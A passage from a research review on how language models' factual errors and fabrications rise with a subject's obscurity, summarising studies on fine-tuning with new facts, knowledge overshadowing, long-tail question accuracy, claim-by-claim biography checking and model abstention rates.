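The mix of known and new facts in the training set matters, as well as the number of new ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on four attributes of invented people, such as their university major. When every example of one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it already knew. A small number of new facts did severe damage when the training set had no known facts of the same type, but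 much less when it included some.

Dang and colleagues link these errors to weaker attention to the person's name, and found that adding a few known facts late in training largely repaired it. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable, and attributed the errors to the feed-forward layers, where models store facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit Zucchet's account better, because training only the feed-forward layers caused almost the whole drop, while training only the attention layers caused little. The two accounts may still be compatible, because changes in feed-forward layers can alter what later attention layers pick out.

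Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to ordinary instruction data, a set of 3,468 requests and human-written replies. They split each reply into separate claims, asked the base model several questions about each claim, and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. If too little remained, they replaced the reply with a refusal. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on either the original or the rewritten replies and asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

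| | Original replies | Rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 500 requests | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims, as a share of claims made | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |

Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the other version fabricated facts. But the model also gave only half as many correct facts, and on another test it sometimes refused questions about well-known subjects. A different method, which only deleted claims to which the model assigned a low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with 3 refusals. As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the model probably needed examples of refusal to learn when to abstain.

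### Frequent associations that displace rare ones

A model can also store a fact and still give a more common answer instead. GPT-4's error about the author of *Choke* looks like an example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one of their examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because the strong association between the country and its leader outweighs the word "singer".

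To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on pairs of statement groups built from random tokens. The statements in a pair shared most of their words but had different answers, and one group appeared more often than the other. The researchers recorded how often a model gave the frequent group's answer to the rare group's question, and divided this by how often it gave that answer where it was correct. The resulting rate, R, followed a logarithmic law:

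R = α log(P/P₀)

P is the number of frequent statements divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, increasing the imbalance from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as increasing it from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose with the logarithm of the question's length relative to the part that distinguishes it, so a single decisive word is easier to overlook in a long question. For models fine-tuned on other tasks, the fitted law predicted error rates with an average relative error of 8%. The experiments only tested imbalances up to 100:1, but the imbalance between famous and obscure people can be far larger.

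R also rose with model size, although Hron and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors about their training facts. Hron and colleagues counted every wrong answer, while Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where a frequent answer replaced a rare one. Both findings could hold if a larger model remembers more facts overall but still applies frequent patterns too broadly.

Zhang and colleagues also devised a way to recover displaced answers. It compares a model's predictions with and without the neglected words, then favors answers that depend on them. On their own test, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training, which suggests that the model already had much of the information it was failing to use.

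Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models for the same failure. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. In one example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" must be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein, but a model may choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and models often chose the wrong scientist even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately.

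Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theorem in which the more frequent association wins. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates, a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact. They also did not control how often the models had seen each association.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) controlled how often models saw a fact by training three existing models further on text about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in a pair shared several facts, but the text linked one of those facts to one person more often than to the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models increasingly favored the person they had seen with that fact more often. A score of this preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. The score compares the probabilities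 of two names, so it does not measure how often the models would have answered wrongly.

These results suggest that the risk of fabrication about a person depends on more than how often that person appears in the training data. If so, a model should be more likely to invent things about an obscure researcher who shares a surname and field with a famous one than about an equally obscure researcher with a distinctive name.

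### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones, and some results differed even between small models. Late repetition helped T5 but made GPT-2 worse. The same imbalance had about nine times as large an effect in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

Invented facts may also behave differently from real ones, which is why Gekhman and colleagues avoided them. A person's name in the synthetic biographies gives no clue to their birthplace or employer, whereas real attributes are related, so a large model can sometimes infer a fact it never saw or make a more convincing wrong guess. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of realistic names and random strings shows that even the choice of invented names can determine the result.

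Allen-Zhu and Li's 100 or 1,000 exposures also can't be converted into the number of web pages a model would need to see to answer reliably about a real person. In a synthetic biography, each exposure states a fact completely and clearly, while a mention of a real person on the web may give only a name. The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on the rest of the training data, as the effect of junk text in their experiments shows.

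The models trained from scratch were also not taught when to abstain and had no access to search. The experiments provide good evidence that fewer exposures cause more errors, but their results cannot be used to predict how often a commercial model will invent facts about a person of a given obscurity. Estimating that rate requires asking the model about real people and things.

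## Factual questions sorted by how well known their subject is

Researchers can measure how a model's errors depend on obscurity by asking it short factual questions about famous and obscure real subjects. Two large studies did this in late 2022. One measured how well known a subject was by counting relevant documents in the models' training text, and the other used Wikipedia page views.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

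In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents a model could have learned each answer from. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They ran entity-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of text and matched the results to two widely used question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

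A document can mention both names without answering the question. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents, even though this count was rough. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The prompts included example questions with answers but no examples of declining to answer, so most of the other replies were probably wrong answers.

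The number of documents that mention only the subject of the question, or only the answer, predicted accuracy less well. Both counts tracked accuracy across all the questions, but when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted whether the model would be right. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that passages mentioning both subject and answer predict accuracy best.

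Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves and found that they were easier for people and models that had the information. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant training documents. Models showed the same pattern when given a paragraph containing the answer.

The researchers also tested whether relevant documents in the training data caused the higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the text), and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model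 had also done badly on them. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may account for a small part of the drop. The result otherwise agrees with the experiments on invented facts, and it comes from real facts in ordinary web text.

Larger models were more accurate, but progress on rare facts was slow. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵. Both figures show how slow the improvement was, but they are a poor basis for a forecast because they come from extending the trend far beyond any model tested.

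Adding more sources of text may not help much with rare facts either. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts across five training collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others.

### Page views and when to search

To count relevant documents, one needs the training text and the correct answer, and a user has neither. But anyone can look up page views for the subject of a question beforehand, and Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked in *When Not to Trust Language Models* whether these would predict a model's errors.

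PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The most accurate of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered about 35% correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects. Two smaller models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000 questions, so more than tripling the number of parameters gained one percentage point. On questions about popular subjects, larger models did clearly better.

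Guessing may have raised even these low scores. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and if it answers "red" when asked for an object's color, it will sometimes be right. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and it hardly depended on page views. The link with popularity was much stronger for facts that are hard to guess, such as the director of a film.

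Mallen and colleagues then gave the models a paragraph from Wikipedia along with each question. With this simple form of retrieval, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without it. GPT-3's accuracy on the full set rose by about seven percentage points with retrieval.

That gain was a net figure. Retrieval changed GPT-3's answer from wrong to right on 17% of all questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped but only 14% of those where it did harm, which suggests that unhelpful paragraphs often led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This happened mostly with popular subjects, because GPT-3 could already answer questions about those without retrieval.

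The researchers had models search only when the subject had few page views. They used part of the data to choose a separate threshold for each kind of question. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points above the best method that treated all questions the same way. It could also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Small models gained little because they answered so few questions correctly without searching that searching was nearly always better.

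The method is less useful for the most obscure subjects. A private person or a small shop usually has no Wikipedia article, so there are no page views to check and no paragraph to retrieve.

### Separating wrong answers from abstentions

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model invents an answer, so Sun and colleagues counted wrong answers and abstentions separately in their Head-to-Tail test. They put 18,171 questions to 16 models and told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. As with the film titles described earlier, they divided subjects into three groups that each account for a third of total popularity, and they asked equal numbers of questions about each group.

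The table shows their results for two models. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | GPT-4: most popular | GPT-4: middle | GPT-4: least popular | Llama 2-70B: most popular | Llama 2-70B: middle | Llama 2-70B: least popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Abstained | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |
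| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 39% | 30% | 20% | 36% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 37% | 37% | 46% | 65% | 71% | 86% |

Both models were less accurate on less popular subjects, but only Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about them. GPT-4 abstained so much more often that its fabrication rate out of all questions fell from 23.3% to 15.9%. Llama 2 abstained at almost the same rate for all three groups, so its rate of wrong answers rose by nearly as much as its accuracy fell.

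The last row is the most useful for someone who has just received an answer, because it shows how often GPT-4 was wrong when it did answer. Declining to answer some questions reduced the number of inventions, but the answers GPT-4 still gave about the least popular subjects were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the most popular.

Some models hardly abstained. The older LLaMA-33B gave wrong answers to about 80% of all questions and abstained on less than 2%, even though it received the same instruction to say "unsure". Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain the contrast with GPT-4.

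A popular subject did not guarantee a correct answer either. For the most popular tenth of the top group, GPT-4 answered 46% of questions correctly and 21% incorrectly. Many questions ask for a little-known detail about a well-known subject. For example, GPT-4 named Balliol as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, instead of Churchill College, Cambridge.

In *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), Li and colleagues studied longer replies. They sorted the 5,000 entities mentioned most often in Wikipedia into ten groups by frequency, then asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce about 100 entities from each group. Fabrication rates rose in three distinct steps as frequency fell. They were lowest for the most frequently mentioned group, which contained a tenth of the entities but more than 85% of the mentions.

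The steps may not reflect a real threshold, because with only about 100 entities per group, chance differences could make a gradual rise look stepped. All the entities were among the 5,000 most frequent, so the test included nothing truly obscure. The researchers used GPT-4 to check the replies from its own knowledge and counted only the statements it labeled false as fabricated. They left out statements it could not label true or false, so the count probably missed some inventions about the less familiar entities.

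In *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models to explain terms from the least frequent tenth of article titles in a Wikipedia dataset, and people checked the explanations. They used a regression to separate frequency from other influences and found that rarer terms led to more errors even within this group.

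### A test with seven levels of obscurity

The models in these early studies are now several generations old. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models from 27 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The project grew out of an informal test. For three years, Li and a few colleagues had asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at Li's university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described Hackergame as a contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

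The full test has 1,400 questions, divided equally among seven tiers. Many ask when an institution or place was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, and later removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places had the same name.

Six models of increasing ability define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Questions that the sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cannot answer correctly go into the seventh tier.

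| Tier | Model that had to answer correctly | Gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in parameters, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy averaged over the seven tiers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. This fits the evidence that each parameter can store only a limited amount of information.

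Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each word. For these models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used per word explained 41%. Facts seem to be spread across the whole model, including the parts not used for a given word.

The differences between tiers also help reconcile the two 2022 studies. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts improved steadily with model size, but Mallen and colleagues found almost no improvement. In Li's test, size made the most difference in the middle tiers, because small models could already answer most of the easiest questions and even the largest open models could answer few of the hardest. A study can therefore find a large effect of size or almost none, depending on how obscure its questions are.

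The strongest models scored about 80% or more overall, including GPT-5.5 Pro at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.5%. On the hardest tier, the best scores were about 22–28%, and half of all models scored about 8% or less. Scores on that tier include some lucky guesses, and Li judged nine of its questions too easy for it.

Newer models were little or no more accurate than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After adjusting for size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other researchers have found that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months on general benchmarks. If the same rate applied to obscure facts, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

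A smaller improvement remains possible, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.33 points a month, or about four points a year. Making a model about 1.8 times larger would produce the same yearly gain. Models of a given size improved much faster on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, gaining about two points a month. Recent progress in reasoning has not brought a comparable improvement in the recall of obscure facts.

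Reasoning before answering did not help much either. Across 30 pairs of models with and without this step, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and it did not help on the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it cannot supply one that is missing.

### Tiers defined by the models themselves

A question's tier depends on which models answered it, so the test cannot show by itself that obscurity causes errors. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a weaker model in the set of six had answered correctly and a stronger one had not. Some of these questions were probably ambiguous, but dropping them also removed evidence against the expected pattern, so the link with model size may look more consistent than it is.

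The design also favors the six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 90% on the sixth tier because that tier consists of questions it had answered correctly. Li therefore left Gemini out of the comparison of commercial models, but kept the five open models in the analysis of size. When Li predicted each open model's size from a calculation that excluded that model, the fit was almost unchanged.

Other measures suggest that the tiers follow obscurity. Researchers in the third tier had a median of 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in the seventh. Among 78 institutions, places and similar subjects with page-view data, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly.

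Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions that asked for the subject's name and 47% of those that asked for its founding year. For subjects with articles in five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame helps a model learn the name more than the date, because every text about a famous bridge contains its name but few say when it opened. Models also tend to invent years, because any plausible year looks like an answer. Depending on the group of questions, 37–47% of answers about years were wrong, compared with less than 1% of answers about capitals.

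### How scoring changed the results

An earlier version of the test deducted points for wrong answers. Two outside reviewers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring did not match its description in the paper and that the results for leading models depended heavily on the size of the deduction. In response, Li removed the deduction. A model's score is now the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tiers.

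The change overturned one of the original findings, that every model scored close to zero on the hardest tier. The models had been answering some of these questions correctly, but the deductions for wrong answers had cancelled out the credit. For example, a model that gets 25 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 50 scores zero if each wrong answer loses a point. The deduction hardly affected the overall link between accuracy and model size.

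Without a deduction for wrong answers, however, cautious models look less knowledgeable than they are. Scores for Claude Opus fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8. The test is meant to estimate the size of commercial models from what they know, and it would put Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the later versions abstaining far more often, which scores no better than answering wrongly. When Li applied a mild deduction for wrong answers, most of the drop disappeared.

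The effect was large in an earlier pair of Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, while abstentions on the fifth tier rose from 15% to 85%. The results don't show how many of the declined questions Sonnet 4 could have answered, so its score is best read as a minimum. A low score here can also go with a low fabrication rate. On questions from the three hardest tiers that they did not answer correctly, Claude models gave a wrong answer only about 11% of the time on average, compared with 98% for GPT-4.1.

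### The same fact in two directions

A model may accept a fact when the question begins with a famous name but reject it when the question begins with an obscure one. In an example from *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), the open model OLMo 2 recognized that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

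The researchers studied four relationships that hold in both directions, such as marriage. To estimate how often each entity occurs, they searched for its known names in Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of training text for the OLMo models. They looked at pairs in which one name occurred more than 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times.

For about 1,000 such married couples, the largest OLMo 2 model said "yes" to 70.9% of questions that began with the more frequent name, but to only 45.0% of the same questions with the names swapped. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common. When both names occurred more than 100,000 times, the rates were nearly the same, at 66.6% in one direction and 67.3% in the other. Siblings and twinned towns showed smaller gaps, and bordering places showed almost none.

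He and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the better-known entity first. A model's training data would then contain many sentences that start with Diego Maradona and mention his brother, but few that start with Raul. They did not test this explanation directly. All the statements were true, so the model might also have answered "yes" more often when a question opened with a familiar name, whether or not it had learned the fact.

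The finding matters because people usually look up an obscure person by name. The experiment used only yes-or-no questions, but if the pattern also holds for open questions, a user who asks about Raul Maradona's family may get a worse answer than one who asks about Diego's.

### Invented medical codes

One study of medical coding found almost no link between frequency and fabrication. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases marked. The models had to give each phrase its numerical code from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the catalogue's current American edition.

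The researchers used software to find medical concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries and counted how often each one appeared. Rarer concepts had a slightly higher share of invented codes, but the correlation with frequency was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. How often a phrase's exact wording appeared made no detectable difference.

Discharge summaries are a doubtful measure of what was in the models' training data, so this is weaker evidence against a link with obscurity than it looks. Doctors name conditions and tests in these notes but don't normally add SNOMED codes. To give the right code, a model must have been trained on text that contains the concept and its code together. A published catalogue gives each concept its own entry, however often doctors mention it, so a very common concept may appear beside its code no more often than a rare one.

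Many of the phrases that led to the most invented codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which supports this explanation. These are among the most common terms in a hospital, but they could appear thousands of times in a model's training data without their codes. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that, for trivia questions, the number of documents about a subject stopped predicting accuracy when few of those documents also contained the answer.

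The correlation also leaves out most of the errors, because it counts only codes that do not exist and the models more often gave a real code for a different concept. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 45% of the codes were correct, 14% were invented and 41% were real but wrong, though some of the real but wrong codes were close to the right concept. If models tend to give a familiar wrong code for a rare concept, the correlation would not reflect that.

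Two features of the method make a weak correlation more likely. The prompt required a code for every phrase, so the models could not abstain when they were unsure. The correlation also uses raw counts, so a few very common concepts can dominate it. Mallen and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce this problem, and so did Li.

Born and colleagues found a somewhat clearer pattern with specificity. Models invented codes slightly more often for narrow concepts than for broad ones, with a correlation of 0.09. The researchers suggest that codes for broad concepts appear more often in training text, but they could not check this because they did not have that text. A direct test would use an open model and count how often each concept appears beside its code in the model's training text.

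## Biographies and descriptions of little-known people

When asked to describe someone, a model chooses which facts to include, whereas a short factual question specifies the fact it must supply. The model can write two safe sentences or thirty specific claims. Each claim is another chance to be wrong, and one reply often mixes true and false claims. Researchers therefore have to divide a biography into claims and check each one, because they can't mark the whole reply right or wrong as they would a date.

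### Checking a biography claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed a method that many later studies use. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia articles. An OpenAI model, InstructGPT, split each biography into statements containing one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the split. Fact-checkers then checked every statement against Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

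For example, one sentence named three television shows in which Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared. It was split into eight statements. Wikipedia supported four of them but not the two claims that she had appeared in two of the shows. The remaining two statements were irrelevant because they only described those two shows.

A model's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it writes. Requests it declines don't count. ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, but 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the least known. People in the best-known group each had at least 100,000 mentions in Wikipedia or page views, whichever was higher, and those in the least-known group had fewer than 100.

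ChatGPT's remaining statements were not all inventions, as about 32% of its statements were unsupported and 10% were irrelevant. Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%. More of its statements were irrelevant (16%) than unsupported (12%), because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its score also fell by about half between the best-known and least-known people.

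Claims later in a biography were less accurate. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which texts mention often, and a later claim may build on an earlier mistake. A model that writes more can also invent more at the same accuracy score. In a separate automated comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. GPT-4's biographies would therefore have contained nearly two-thirds more unsupported claims.

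The method also weights every claim equally, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. A wrong birth year counts as much as an invented criminal record, although false accusations are far more likely to lead to legal complaints.

A bigger concern for obscure people is that a claim may be true even though Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about people in the two rarest groups and searched the whole web for evidence. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The sample is small, so the share of unsupported claims that are true could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Even 27% would raise ChatGPT's score for the least-known people only from 16% to about 38%, less than half its score for the best-known. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore can't explain most of the decline.

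True details that no accessible source records could matter more for private individuals. Everyone in the study had a Wikipedia article, whereas a fact-checker may find nothing about a local teacher or a junior employee. A count of unsupported claims about such people would include these true details along with inventions.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also tested language models as fact-checkers. A checker that worked without retrieved text could make the same kind of guess as the model it was checking. One marked as true the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Checkers that first retrieved passages from Wikipedia did better, and the best came within two percentage points of the human scores.

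The effect of obscurity persists in newer models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) applied this kind of scoring to descriptions of rivers, disasters and cars. Scores correlated strongly with popularity, although GPT-5 did better than the other two models at every level of popularity. All three models scored lower in Chinese than in English, and the results depended on which source the checker used.

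### Names from real conversations

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,919 names from one million real chatbot conversations, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page. The names range from Nigeria to Jeyam Driving School. Fifteen models each wrote a paragraph about every name, and an automated version of the FActScore method checked the claims against pages from a Google search.

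The study reports the share of claims that the pages supported and a stricter score, the share of names for which every claim was supported. On 5,891 names that the five leading models all described, the pages supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims, but only 39.7% of its descriptions had no unsupported claims. GPT-4o made about 27 claims per description. If its errors had fallen at random, only about 26% of descriptions would have had none, so the errors were concentrated in some descriptions. The 95.1% also includes statements that could hardly be wrong, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university.

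All eight models in one comparison had lower strict scores for names without Wikipedia pages. The strict score counts an abstention as a failure, so abstentions could explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain most of it, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops and abstained on fewer than 5% of all names.

Mistakes by the automated checker are harder to rule out. The researchers reviewed by hand claims from three models that the checker had marked unsupported, and 19% to 27% of them, depending on the model, were not real errors. These shares were similar across models, but the researchers did not compare names with and without Wikipedia pages. If the checker more often lacked a good source for the names without pages, the true gap is smaller than the measured one.

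The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Zhao and colleagues removed names with several meanings and names for which their search found no usable web page.

Web search helped only slightly. The researchers tested four models with and without it. Three had somewhat higher strict scores with search, and the fourth scored lower. But in the earlier test on short questions, a retrieved paragraph helped a great deal with obscure subjects. A description gives the model more room to add claims that the retrieved pages don't contain.

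Zhao and colleagues looked at 119 unsupported claims from two of the models that search the web. In 44% of cases, the model had retrieved the right information but did not follow it. The search returned irrelevant pages in only 4%. Another 18% came from web pages that contradicted each other, and 28% were mistakes by the checker.

### Which people models recognize

A model can fill a biography with safe generalities without knowing anything about the person. Li and Shi measured models' knowledge directly by testing 36 models on 4,685 people and things in 54 groups. Each prompt gave a name and a short description, such as a mathematics professor's university and research area, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognize the name.

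Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each reply with a reference answer and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that went beyond the prompt. Li and Shi's score, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses had little effect.

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Chinese mathematical olympiad gold medalists | 0.03 |
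| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |

The Nobel figure comes from a separate run with smaller comparison samples. In that run, researchers scored 0.46 and international medalists 0.19, so the gap between laureates and the other groups is slightly smaller than it appears in the table.

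The order of the groups is more reliable than the exact scores. When GPT-5.1 judged a sample of the same replies as Gemini, it ranked the groups in the same order but gave credit less often for replies about working researchers (a rate of 0.18, compared with Gemini's 0.42) and international medalists (0.03, compared with 0.12). For competition medalists, the instructions also limited credit to facts in the reference answer or major, well-documented achievements, so a true but minor detail might receive no credit.

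Li and Shi's test of all 103 medalists from China's 2009 national programming olympiad shows that winning a prize adds little to how well models recognize a person. Gold medalists had an average recognition score of 0.10, silver medalists 0.03 and bronze medalists 0.02. Of the 49 bronze medalists, 28 were not recognized by any model. The medalist with the highest score, 0.39, had become a computer vision professor at Stanford.

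### Why citations predict so little

Citations explained only about a fifth of the variation in researchers' recognition. The h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, explained no more. The average researcher in the tenth with the lowest h-index was known to 18% of models, compared with 60% for the tenth with the highest.

Models can know less about a person than about that person's work, partly because people can write a great deal about the work without naming its creator. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. No model mentioned Weng when describing Tianshou. In seven of ten such pairs, the product scored higher than the person. Naming the product in the prompt did not help models recall more about its creator, which suggests that they had little stored about the person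 rather than failing to connect the person with the product.

Among people with similar citation counts, faculty at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than faculty at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. Li and Shi attribute this to there being more English-language web text about people at the leading institutions, but they inferred the amount of text rather than measuring it.

In Li's earlier test, having few citations limited how widely models recognized a researcher, but having many did not guarantee recognition. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognized by more than 15% of the models, and many with over 10,000 were recognized by fewer than a quarter. Only 18% of models recognized Dan Suciu, a computer scientist with about 24,000 citations. All of them recognized Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 but is known for FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models.

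The weak link also depends on who was in the sample. Li and Shi's figure covers only 603 researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations, and a narrower range of citation counts leaves less variation for them to explain. Li's earlier sample included researchers with fewer than 100 citations, which may be one reason citations explained more there.

### Models that abstain and models that always write

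A low score does not show that models invented something, because replying "unknown" and inventing a career both score zero.

In the main study, models gave about 128,000 replies that were not refusals, and 34% of these contained no fact that earned credit. This share is not a fabrication rate, because some of those replies contained only generalities or repeated the prompt. Replies that earned credit may also have contained false facts, since they needed only one correct fact.

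Li and Shi's results for 258 news events are clearer because Li and Shi report both recognition and abstention. They sorted the events by Wikipedia page views in the first year. The last column is the remainder, which includes vague replies as well as fabricated ones.

| Events | Recognized | Abstained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed tenth | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Least-viewed tenth | 61% | 12% | 27% |

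Models abstained more often on obscure events, but not often enough to make up for what they didn't know, so wrong answers grew almost sevenfold. These figures can't be applied directly to private individuals because they are for events, and even the least-viewed events had Wikipedia articles.

The averages also hide a sharp division between models. Li and Shi found that some models often replied "unknown", while others never did and wrote a confident biography for every name. Both groups received the same invitation to abstain, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

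In Li's earlier test, models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On the three hardest levels, Google's smaller Gemma models gave wrong answers to 89–97% of the questions they did not get right, and abstained on the rest. The small versions of GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 3–4% of such questions. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to 10% and Gemini 3 Flash to 35%.

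Becker and colleagues showed, by rewriting training replies, that training can move a model from one group toward the other. A biography is therefore some evidence that the model has information about the person if the model often abstains, but not if it never does. Asking the model which names it has the most information about is not a reliable substitute, because in Li and Shi's study such rankings mostly followed general fame.

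### One person's life under another's name

A model looks up stored facts by name, so it can attribute one person's facts to another with the same name. It may write a biography of the wrong person, or one that combines several lives.

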